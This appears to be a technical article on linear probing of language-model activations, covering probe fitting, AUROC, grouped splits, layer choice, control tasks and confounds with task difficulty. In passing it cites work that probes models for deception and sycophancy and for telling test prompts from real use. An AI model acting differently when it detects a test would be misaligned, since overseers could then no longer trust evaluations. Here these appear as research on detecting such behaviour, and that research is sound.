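# Linear probing of transformer activations for task properties, with controls for difficulty

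## Linear probes, activations and task properties

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts a property of a task from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing that task. The probe may predict something about the prompt's text, the kind of problem it states, whether the language model will solve it, or whether the prompt is a test rather than a real request. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model's internal states carry, and they hope to use them to predict mistakes or detect that a benchmark has leaked into the training data. Probes take little compute to fit and often score very well, but the scores are hard to interpret. The property a probe is meant to predict usually correlates with other properties, especially the task's difficulty, and the probe can score well by detecting those instead.

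### Activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so every token has one running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the vector after layer ℓ as

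h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) probes Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 4,000 activations, or about 20 million numbers. Many probes use only one activation per prompt, taken at the last token, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt.

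### The probe and its score

A linear probe turns an activation h into a score:

s = w·h + b.

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and adds the constant b to get a score. For Qwen3-14B, this means fitting 5,121 numbers. The researcher collects activations for prompts with known labels, chooses w and b so that prompts with the property get high scores, and then tests the probe on prompts not used for fitting. The language model stays frozen, meaning that its own weights don't change. If the label is yes or no, a score above some threshold counts as a yes, and if the label is a quantity, such as the number of steps in a proof, the score is the estimate.

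A probe's accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct, can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a model that solved about 95% of the problems in GSM8K, a grade-school maths benchmark. A predictor that labelled every answer correct would be about 95% accurate on this model's answers but would find none of the mistakes.

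Most of the work on task properties therefore reports AUROC, the chance that a random positive item scores above a random negative one. Suppose a model answers five questions, three of them correctly, and a probe for correctness gives the correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and the wrong answers 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tied pair counts as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the proportions of the two labels. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold.

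Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name "probe" and the practice of comparing layers, though they worked with image classifiers. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer and compared these probes to thermometers that measure a system at many points without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error in naming the pictured object fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The error fell even though a later layer works only from the earlier layer's output and so cannot contain more information about the image. Alain and Bengio's explanation is that the layers change the form of the information. Similarly, a person can spot a lion in a picture but not in the raw code of the image file, although both contain the same information. A linear probe therefore measures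 whether a weighted sum of the activations can recover a property, and a low score does not show that the property is absent.

Language researchers had started fitting similar classifiers slightly earlier. Barez and colleagues place the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019, when the usual targets were properties such as parts of speech and sentence length. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a high score reflects what the activations encode or only what the probe has learned from its training labels.

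### Four kinds of task property

The properties considered here belong to whole tasks, unlike part of speech, which belongs to a word. They fall into four kinds: properties of the text, of the problem it states, of the model's relation to that problem, and of the situation in which the model receives it. Difficulty can be confounded with all four. Difficulty here means how likely a solver is to fail a problem, and the solver must always be specified, since a problem that defeats most people may be easy for a model.

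Length and format are properties of the text, but length can also carry information about whether a model will succeed. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a small Qwen model 444 programming tasks and recorded whether its first attempt passed the tests. A predictor that used only the number of tokens in the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.657. A probe on the activation of the last prompt token reached 0.881, and some of that could in principle come from length. Conversely, a probe trained to predict length could score above chance by picking up how hard the task is for the model.

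Proof depth, the number of rules a solver must chain together, is a property of the problem. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) varied it systematically in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, which, despite its title, studied models' answers and used no activation probes. Each item was a small logic program with a query, and the model had to say whether the program proves the query. The average accuracy of four open models fell from 0.99 at depth 0 to 0.70 at depth 10, where guessing gives 0.5. The median prompt also grew from 133 to 2,543 tokens, and depth and length correlated at 0.97 across the items. A probe trained to predict proof depth from such data could therefore rely on prompt length or difficulty instead. Al-Negheimish and colleagues then asked queries of different depths about the same programs, which held the median length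 at 2,604 tokens, and accuracy still fell from 0.86 to 0.68. Equalising prompt length would therefore not separate depth from difficulty, because depth itself makes the problems harder for these models.

A probe for the type of reasoning a problem requires can be confounded by difficulty when each type comes from its own dataset. In the data of Sahoo and colleagues, Qwen3-14B correctly answered 73.2% of the deductive questions, 93.6% of the inductive ones and 91.2% of the abductive ones, which ask for the best explanation of some observations. A probe that identifies deductive questions might only be detecting questions this model tends to get wrong. It might also be detecting source or layout, which differ across the three datasets.

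Whether the model will succeed depends on both the model and the problem, and it is probably the property people most want to predict. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took activations at the last token of a question, before the model began its answer, and fitted probes to predict whether the answer would be right. Probes fitted on trivia questions also worked on other factual questions, but not on GSM8K. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also predicts success before generation, along with difficulty for people.

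When the property is whether the model fails a problem, difficulty is hardly a separate variable. A problem's difficulty for the probed model is the chance that the model fails it, and the label records whether it did. It remains unclear whether the probe has detected something specific to this model or this attempt, or only that most solvers struggle with such problems. Kirin compares the second possibility to a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard, and who will often be right without watching the student.

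Another task property is whether the model has seen the problem in training. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, notes that when a probe is used to tell seen benchmark items from unseen ones, even a slight difference in difficulty between the two sets can produce a false alarm. If the activation comes from a text that includes the answer, the probe can detect how well the model handles the item and separate the sets even without memorisation. Braun therefore requires activations from the question alone. This helps but cannot fully solve the problem, since Di Cicco and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that success is predictable from the question alone. Matching the sets on difficulty for people would not be enough either, because memorising an item makes it easier for the model that memorised it.

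The last kind of property concerns the situation, and the standard example is whether a prompt is a test or real use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, took test prompts from three benchmarks and real-use prompts from a collection of chats between users and an assistant. Before any matching, the median test prompt had 248 characters and the median chat prompt had 113, and the test prompts followed rigid templates. Devbunova did not compare difficulty, but it very likely also differs, because benchmark designers pick questions that some models get wrong, while many everyday requests have no clearly wrong answer.

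### The case-analysis example

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports probes that decode difficulty from activations, fitted across 60 model variants. When difficulty is also associated with the task label, it is a confound, because a probe trained to predict the label can get its score by decoding difficulty instead.

An invented example puts numbers on this. Take 400 maths problems, half of which need case analysis. This is the method of splitting a problem into situations that together cover every possibility and settling each one separately. To solve |x − 3| = 2x, for instance, one treats x ≥ 3 and x < 3 in turn. Call a problem hard if the probed model fails it more often than not. Case analysis gives a solver more places to slip, so the hard problems are unevenly spread:

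| | Hard | Easy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs case analysis | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Does not need it | 50 | 150 | 200 |

A classifier could take only a problem's difficulty as input and label every hard problem "case analysis" and every easy one "no case analysis". It would be right about 150 problems in the top row and 150 in the bottom row, which is 300 out of 400, or 75%.

Its AUROC is also 0.75. There are 200 × 200 = 40,000 ways to pair a problem that needs case analysis with one that does not. The classifier ranks a pair correctly when the case-analysis problem is hard and the other is easy, which happens in 150 × 150 = 22,500 pairs. The reverse holds in 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, which it ranks incorrectly. The remaining 15,000 pairs are ties, with two hard problems or two easy ones, and each counts as half a correct ranking. The AUROC is therefore (22,500 + 7,500) / 40,000 = 0.75.

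### Three claims

Suppose a probe for case analysis reaches 75% accuracy on problems it was not fitted on, where guessing would give 50%. This shows at least that case analysis is decodable, meaning that the activations predict the label on unseen problems better than a stated baseline, here guessing. That is enough for someone who only wants predictions on problems drawn from the same mixture. But case analysis could be decodable even if the activations carried no information about it except through its correlation with difficulty.

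A stronger claim is that the property is decodable beyond its confounds. The baseline for this claim is 75%, the accuracy achievable from difficulty alone. A probe with 85% accuracy would beat it, although prompt length or wording might still explain the difference. A score of exactly 75% is ambiguous. A probe that detects difficulty perfectly and nothing else gets this score, because it misses all 50 easy problems that need case analysis and wrongly flags all 50 hard problems that do not. A probe that detects case analysis itself, but unreliably, could get the same score by misclassifying about a quarter of the problems in every cell of the table. Both probes make 100 mistakes, so the only way to distinguish them is to check which problems they get wrong.

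The strongest claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that its answers would change if the information were missing or different. No score on unseen problems can establish this, however good the controls, because activations may contain information that no later layer uses, as Barez and colleagues note, and a probe will detect it just as readily. Testing for use requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports one such test of whether models use the distinction between tests and real use. Probes found a strong signal, but adding the corresponding direction to the activations at a single layer barely changed the behaviour of three models. The intervention may only have been too weak, and the paper's main experiments act on several layers at once.

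## Training a probe and choosing the layer and token

To fit a probe for case analysis, a researcher runs each of the 400 problems through the frozen model once and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. Setting aside 80 problems for testing, 40 of each kind, leaves 320 for fitting. The researcher must also choose a fitting method and a penalty on large weights. The test result is too optimistic if the test problems influence any of these choices, including the layer and token.

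### Fitting the weights

The dimensions of an activation differ widely in scale, so researchers usually standardise them first by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They compute these means and standard deviations on the training problems only, then use the same values to rescale the test problems. Computing them on all 400 problems would let the test problems slightly influence the probe.

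Logistic regression turns the probe's score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is now the standardised activation. It chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖².

The sum runs over the training problems, and y is 1 for a problem that needs case analysis and 0 for one that does not. A problem adds little to the sum when the probe gives its true label a high probability. The last term penalizes large weights, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

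Ridge regression codes the labels as +1 and −1 and minimises squared errors instead. If the matrix X holds one standardised activation per row and y holds the labels, it minimises ‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖², and the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. Braun uses ridge regression because its predictions are linear in the labels. One matrix calculation then serves for every reshuffling of the labels, which makes permutation tests cheap.

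The simplest method takes the difference of the class means,

w = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the average activation of the problems with the property and μ₋ the average of those without it. It has no penalty to choose, but it absorbs confounds directly. Suppose that needing case analysis adds a vector a to a problem's activation, that being hard adds a vector d, and that everything else averages out. In the invented example, 75% of the case-analysis problems are hard and 25% of the others are, so

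μ₊ − μ₋ = (a + 0.75d) − 0.25d = a + 0.5d.

More data will not remove the 0.5d, because it comes from the mixture of problems. Logistic and ridge regression fit weights to predict the label, so they can find a direction that responds to a and ignores d if a is large enough relative to the noise. If a is zero, all three methods detect only difficulty.

Differences of means work better on paired data, where subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the method with logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using test data that differed in form or subject from the training data. Logistic regression did better for deception (a best AUROC of 0.722 against 0.696) and for recognising high-stakes situations (0.774 against 0.737). The difference of means did better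 for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, with 0.879. Neither method is reliably better, and the choice of token, discussed below, seems to have mattered at least as much.

### The penalty

With activations the size of Qwen3-14B's, the probe for case analysis has 5,121 parameters but only 320 training problems. When there are more dimensions than problems, some set of weights will almost always reproduce the training labels exactly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training problems is therefore no evidence that the probe detects case analysis. Infinitely many sets of weights achieve that score, and most of them rely on chance patterns in these 320 problems.

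The penalty favours small weights, which makes the probe rely on directions in which the activations vary a lot. In ridge regression, it multiplies the probe's weight along each principal component by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the sum of the squared training activations along that component. With λ = 100, a component with s² = 900 keeps 90% of its weight and one with s² = 10 keeps 9%. The probe loses some real information but much more noise, because fitting small accidental differences takes very large weights.

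If λ is too large, the probe misses useful differences, so researchers try several values and compare them by cross-validation. They divide the training problems into, say, five parts called folds, fit the probe on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been held out once. Software often takes C, the inverse of λ, so a small C means a strong penalty. *Masked by Consensus* (2026), which probes for answer correctness, tried only C = 0.01 and C = 0.1, while Bajwa and Poesio took λ = 10 from earlier work without tuning it.

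Some researchers also reduce the number of dimensions before fitting. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into a model's written reasoning and used probes to predict how the model would continue. They joined the activations of three tokens into one vector of 10,752 numbers and kept the 128 directions along which these vectors varied most, which accounted for 52.7% of the variance at layer 22. The reduction does not use the labels, so it can discard a direction that encodes the property but has little variance.

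Uneven labels also need correcting, because a probe can fit the training data fairly well by favouring the common label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where it answered directly, and trained a probe to predict which copies would produce the right answer. Only 17% did for one model and 28% for another, so the researchers trained on equal numbers of successes and failures and reported AUROC. Other researchers keep all the items and give the rarer label more weight.

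### Keeping related items together

A random split gives a fair test only if the items are unrelated. If the 400 problems included 20 rewordings of one equation, a random split would put some in the training set and some in the test set. The probe could then classify the test versions correctly by memorising the equation's label. All versions of a problem therefore have to be on the same side of the split, as do multiple answers to one problem, tokens from one answer, and problems generated from one template.

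In one case, a random split pushed probe accuracy below chance. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to detect when a passage contradicts what the model has learned. The dataset contained each example twice, once with a conflict and once without. When the random split separated a pair, the test item was nearly a copy of a training item with the opposite label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 with the random split and 0.56 when Yen kept each pair on the same side of the split, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

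Leakage can also distort a finer result while barely changing the main score. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used a small transformer probe, not a linear one, to predict whether a model's reasoning would end in a correct answer. Each problem had at least four attempts, and under a random split of attempts, 97.6% of the validation attempts shared a problem with the training data. For the smaller of two models, the AUROC was 0.817 under this split and 0.814 with whole problems held out. The team also compared how often the probe missed two kinds of failure, controlling for difficulty and other variables, and had decided in advance to count only differences above 0.08. The difference was 0.085 under the random split and 0.037 under the split by problem, so the random split would have turned a negative result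 into a positive one.

In other checks, splitting without grouping did little harm. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors in reasoning, found that grouping by base problem changed AUROC by at most 0.003 across five models. Jia and Mu found that grouping by question changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. The size of the leak depends on how closely related the items are and whether they share a label. Grouping takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to skip it.

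Holding out whole sources is a harder test. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, probes trained on four types of error still flagged a fifth, unseen type. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts from the training dataset, but the best of the five reached only 0.706 on a separate set of role-playing scenarios. Such a test is impossible when each label comes from a single source, as with the three types of reasoning in Sahoo and colleagues' data, because holding out a source would remove its label from training.

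### The choice of token

For a text of T tokens, a probe can use the last token's activation, h_T, or the average over all tokens, (h₁ + … + h_T)/T. The last token can draw on everything before it, but the model may not have gathered the relevant information there. The average includes every token, but averaging over hundreds of tokens can hide a difference in one word.

In Bajwa and Poesio's results, the best tokens to probe depended on the task. Whether a situation is high-stakes depends on details spread over the whole conversation, and logistic regression did best there when token scores were averaged over the text. The two last-token probes scored only 0.687 and 0.686. In the sycophancy data, the replies followed a template and usually differed only in the final word, so the last-token probes did better than averaging. Attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token,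 came close to the best method on both tasks. However, its weights depend on the activations, so the probe is no longer strictly linear.

Researchers can compare token choices on validation data. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), which probes for whether a model can answer a question, uses activations averaged over tokens because this did best on the validation set of every dataset.

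The choice of token can change which property the probe detects. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) gave two models multiple-choice science questions and probed for the option the model would pick. A probe at the line break after the last option could identify the choice in the middle layers, while probes at the tokens just before the answer could do so only in later layers. Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters but kept the options in their original order. The probe at the line break still identified the chosen option's position but not its letter, while near the answer, probes identified the letter but not the position. Before the shuffle, each position always had the same letter, so a high score at either place could not have shown which of the two the probe had detected.

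Formatting tokens also need care. In a chat model, the last prompt token usually belongs to the template around the user's message and is the same for every prompt. This doesn't harm a last-token probe in later layers, because attention has brought information from the message into that token by then. But formatting tokens dilute an average over all tokens. Before Bajwa and Poesio removed them, they made up 53% of the tokens in the high-stakes training data. Yen found that software had inserted the start-of-text token twice for a Mistral model. With the duplicate, the probe scored 0.534, close to chance. Removing it changed both the score and the selected layer.

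### Activations taken after the answer

If the probe for case analysis used the activation at the end of the model's solution, it might detect the words "Case 1" and "Case 2" in the solution, which would be little evidence of what the model had worked out from the problem. Even without such words, the activation could indicate whether the solution had gone wrong. The model fails most hard problems, and most case-analysis problems in the example are hard, so a probe that detected failed solutions would score above chance on case analysis.

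This is why Braun uses only the question when testing whether a model has seen a benchmark item. An activation computed after the correct answer reflects how well the model predicted that answer. Even if the model has memorised the seen items, a probe on such activations may separate them from the unseen ones only by detecting that the model answers them better. The researcher already knows that from the benchmark scores and wants independent evidence of its cause. Braun recommends reporting the post-answer score beside the main result as a diagnostic. A large gap between the two suggests that the post-answer probe has detected competence.

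A probe for whether a given answer is correct needs that answer in the text. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer and probes the last token of each combined text to test whether the activations distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues instead probe the question alone to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Good results on the first task do not guarantee good results on the second, since the activations may distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one even when the model would not have produced the correct one.

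### Comparing layers

Fitting a separate probe at each layer gives a layer profile, the curve of scores from the embedding layer to the last. At the embedding layer, or layer 0, the model has only looked up a vector for each token, and no information has moved between tokens. The average over tokens therefore roughly summarizes which words occur in the prompt. If a probe on this average already scores highly, the vocabulary is enough to predict the label, as absolute-value signs might be in the case-analysis example. The last-token activation at layer 0 cannot replace the average in this check. If every prompt ends in the same template token, that activation is the same for all of them, apart from any position signal the model adds, and a probe on it will score near chance even when the vocabulary predicts the label.

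A probe's score that rises after layer 0 may come from surface features, because later layers combine words into phrases, topics and styles. Braun tested this on small Pythia models by taking texts believed absent from their training data, so that there was no memorisation to detect, and splitting them into two halves that differed in a surface feature. For texts from WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia passages, the probe's accuracy varied by 12.6 percentage points across the layers of one model and 29.1 across those of another, with a peak in the middle of the network. For better-matched texts from the Pile, a large public training corpus, it varied by only 2.7 to 3.9 points. A peak in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that the model computes the probed property there.

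The best layer also varies with the label. Bajwa and Poesio selected layers 12, 20 and 19 of 32 for deception, high stakes and sycophancy. In Jia and Mu's 42-layer model, the linear probe for whether the model would ignore an inserted error did best at layer 10, and the one for whether it would follow the error had its highest AUROC at layer 22. The best layer can be only slightly better than others. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe scored at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so their choice of layer 12 is almost no evidence of where the model represents deception.

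Choosing the layer with the highest test score inflates the result, because that layer probably scored high partly by chance on those particular items. Suppose the true AUROC of the case-analysis probe is 0.80 at every layer. With 40 test problems of each kind, the standard error is about 0.05. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best of 8 layers would score about 0.87 on average, and the best of 40 about 0.91. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors tend to be correlated and the real inflation is smaller, but not zero.

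Choosing the layer on data other than the test set avoids this problem. *LUMOS* uses a development set, and Bajwa and Poesio use cross-validation within the training data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) picks the layer with the highest validation AUROC, but only among layers that reached statistical significance on the test set of TriviaQA, the trivia dataset used for training. This filter leaks a little test information into the TriviaQA results, but not into the results on other datasets.

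Choosing a layer on validation data can still give the wrong layer if the probe will be used in a different setting. Yen trained probes on question answering and applied them to a task in which the model splits a biography into separate claims. Layer 20 had a higher average accuracy than layer 28 on held-out training data (0.88 against 0.82), but on the most closely matched comparison in the new task, AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. Choosing layer 28 after seeing these scores would reintroduce the selection problem, so a claim about that layer would need fresh data or a correction for the number of layers searched.

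### Nested cross-validation on 444 coding tasks

Separate validation and test sets use up many items, which is a problem when there are only a few hundred. Nested cross-validation makes better use of them by repeating the procedure, including the choice of layer and penalty, on many different splits. Di Cicco (2026) applied it to 444 programming tasks in *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States*, another version of the coding study described earlier. The probe again predicted first-attempt success from the last prompt token. Di Cicco saved activations of 2,560 numbers each from layers 29 to 36 of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers.

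There were 50 random outer splits, each with about 355 training tasks and 89 test tasks and the same share of passes on both sides. Each task contributed only one attempt, so no task could fall on both sides. Within every outer split, the procedure ran as follows:

1. Divide the 355 training tasks into five inner folds of 71.
2. For each of the 8 layers and 5 values of C, fit a probe on four folds and score the fifth, until every fold has had its turn. This takes 8 × 5 × 5 = 200 fits.
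3. Pick the layer and C with the best average AUROC and refit the probe on all 355 tasks.
4. Score the 89 test tasks once.

For each fit, the activations were standardised and reduced to the directions that held 95% of the variance, with both steps computed from the training tasks alone. The 89 test tasks were not used to make any choice.

The procedure chose layer 29 in 25 of the 50 splits, layer 30 in 24 and layer 31 in one. It chose C = 0.01, the second-strongest penalty available, in 43 splits. Layer 29 was the lowest layer saved, so the best layer may be below it, as Di Cicco acknowledges. The average test AUROC was 0.931, which describes the whole procedure of choosing and fitting rather than a single probe at layer 29. In a separate comparison that scored every layer on test tasks, the best layer reached 0.934, so choosing the layer by its test score would have raised the result very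 little here. The top layers had similar scores, and averaging over 50 splits had already removed much of the chance variation.

Di Cicco gives a 95% interval of ±0.008, which probably understates the uncertainty. All 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks, and the model solved only about 70 of them on the first attempt, so each test set held about 14 successes. The interval measures how stable the average is when these tasks are reshuffled, but a new sample of tasks could move the result further.

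Di Cicco used the same splits to check whether the probe relied on prompt length, a plausible confound because harder tasks in this benchmark tend to have longer descriptions. A predictor using only the number of prompt tokens reached 0.754, and more flexible models with the same input did no better. After the linear effect of length was removed from every activation dimension, the probe still reached 0.911. In the version quoted earlier, where the probe reached 0.881 and length alone 0.657, the probe reached 0.842 after the same correction. In both versions, the correction lowered the probe's score by less than 0.04 and left it more than 0.15 above the score for length alone. Most of the probe's performance therefore does not depend on a linear effect of prompt length, but it could still come from other signs that a task is hard.

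## What a probe can learn by itself: control tasks and baselines

A probe's score depends on both the activations and what the probe learns from its training labels. Testing on unseen items reveals when a probe has only fitted noise, but not when it has memorised which label goes with a word, template or source that training and test items share. Researchers use control tasks to measure how well a probe can score through such memorisation, and baselines to measure how well a simpler method than probing a trained model would perform.

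### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. They probed ELMo, an older, non-transformer language model. The training set of about 40,000 sentences contained most of the test words, so a probe could learn that "table" is usually a noun just by recognising the word.

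For the control task, they drew one random tag for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If "table" drew the preposition tag, it counted as a preposition in every sentence, in training and test alike. The random tags had roughly the same frequencies as the real ones. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so the probe had to recognise each word and memorise its tag. For words missing from the training data, it could only guess. Hewitt and Liang then defined

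selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They compared linear probes with MLP probes, small neural networks with one or more hidden layers:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
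| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with a large MLP raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 20 points on the random ones, so the extra capacity mostly helped with memorising. Dropout, the usual way to regularise such probes at the time, did not reduce this memorisation, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

The choice was harder for a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The one-layer MLP was more accurate than a simpler bilinear probe (92.3% against 89.0%) but less selective (−0.7 against 6.6). The extra accuracy could come from information that the simpler probe cannot extract or from memorising, and selectivity does not show which.

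These results are one reason to prefer linear probes, although even the linear probe learned 71% of the random tags. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) restricts the probe further by reducing the activations to a varying number of dimensions before fitting, so the probe has fewer weights with which to learn the concept by itself.

### How researchers use control tasks in 2026

Control tasks are now a routine check, often reported in an appendix. Studies of word properties still use the original method. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used selectivity to track 12 properties over the training of two Pythia models. Selectivity was negative throughout for two of them, a word's distance to its grammatical head and its depth in the sentence structure. A fixed random label per word was easier to learn than the true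 label, which depends on the sentence. For properties based on how often words and word sequences occur, Wang and colleagues put different words or sequences in the training and test sets. The control probe then did worse than always predicting the average, so its score was negative, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the score on the real task.

A control task can still change a conclusion. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained nonlinear probes to predict a model's answers to short tasks. When the task was to name an object's colour, the right answer was among a probe's top ten predictions more than 82% of the time. Nadaf rejected six such results after running control tasks, because the probes could score that highly from the frequencies of the colours alone.

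*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for character counts, argues that the recipe does not fit its task because a probe given only a token's identity would have no basis for counting its letters. That holds if the test words are new, but a probe could memorise the letter counts of words in its training set.

For properties of whole tasks, the control task is often simplified to assigning each item a random label. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks this way in their survey and don't mention assigning labels by word or other group. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which probes vision-language models for the answers to four-option questions, assigns each question a random letter.

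If every test item is new and has its own random label, control accuracy is at chance. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of the 400 maths problems and uses the results as labels for a probe. The tosses for the 80 test problems are independent of everything in the training data, so any probe, however large, will be right half the time on average. Selectivity is then the probe's accuracy on the real task minus 50%.

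Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, got this result when they probed whether two countries share a border. They used an MLP with 100 hidden units, which can memorise a great deal, yet control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six models. Selectivity ranged from 0.30 to 0.37 and gave no information beyond the task accuracies of 0.81 to 0.87.

Random labels are also unrelated to difficulty, so high selectivity doesn't rule out a probe that detects only difficulty. Such a probe would get 75% on the real case-analysis labels and 50% on the random ones, a selectivity of 25 points. A probe that detects case analysis itself with 75% accuracy would get the same scores. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates the activations genuinely encode the property, which is too strong when the label has confounds. Assigning each item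 a random label can still expose a programming error, such as fitting the probe on test items. Repeated shuffles also show how much chance scores vary, which is the basis of permutation tests.

### Control labels with structure

A control task is informative only if something other than the property links the labels of training and test items. Suppose a program had generated the 400 problems from 20 templates, and either every problem from a template needed case analysis or none did. The researcher could give every problem a random label assigned to its template. Under a random split, almost every test problem would share its template with some training problems. If the probe got 90% on the random labels and 92% on the real ones, it could have achieved nearly all of its score on the real labels by recognising templates.

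Holding out whole templates would reduce control accuracy to chance, because recognising a template would no longer help the probe. A structured control therefore measures the same leak that a grouped split removes, and this also holds for labels fixed by source. The control is most useful where grouping is impractical, as with token position, since every text has a first token, a second token and so on.

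*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* had this problem with its probes for whether a copied activation leads to the right answer. Activations from early in the step-by-step reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score above chance by estimating an activation's position. The researchers built two controls:

- The origin control gives all activations at one position the same random label, keeping the overall success rate. A probe can do well on it only by recovering the position.
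- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Position 12, say, keeps its success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random.

For Llama 3.1 8B at layer 29, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.836 on the real labels, 0.615 on the origin control and 0.552 on the within-position control. For Qwen 2.5 7B at layer 25, the figures were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532. The within-position control better estimates what position contributes, because it keeps the actual relation between position and success, whereas the origin control replaces it with arbitrary labels. Position therefore explains little of these scores. All 50 probes beat the within-position control, though Qwen's probe for Causal Judgement scored only 0.524, which was 0.042 above the control.

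Neither control rules out the possibility that the probe is detecting question difficulty. The shuffle breaks the link between success and the question, as well as the link between success and the individual activation. If copies succeed more often on easy questions, a probe that detects easy questions would therefore beat both controls. Ruling this out requires comparing activations from the same question.

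*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses another control that accounts for position. Its probes track a state that changes as a model reads a sequence. The control swaps whole label sequences between inputs, so each position keeps its usual mix of labels. On a bracket-matching task, the real probes reached an accuracy of 1.000, while the control probes stayed between 0.2415 and 0.2432, close to the 0.2423 achievable from position alone.

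### Does control accuracy measure the probe?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2, an early transformer language model. Besides a linear probe and an MLP, they used a prompting method that keeps GPT-2 frozen and learns a set of vectors to place before the text, so that GPT-2 outputs the tag itself. They ran all three methods on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

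| Method | Trained: real tags (%) | Trained: random tags (%) | Selectivity | Untrained: real tags (%) | Untrained: random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

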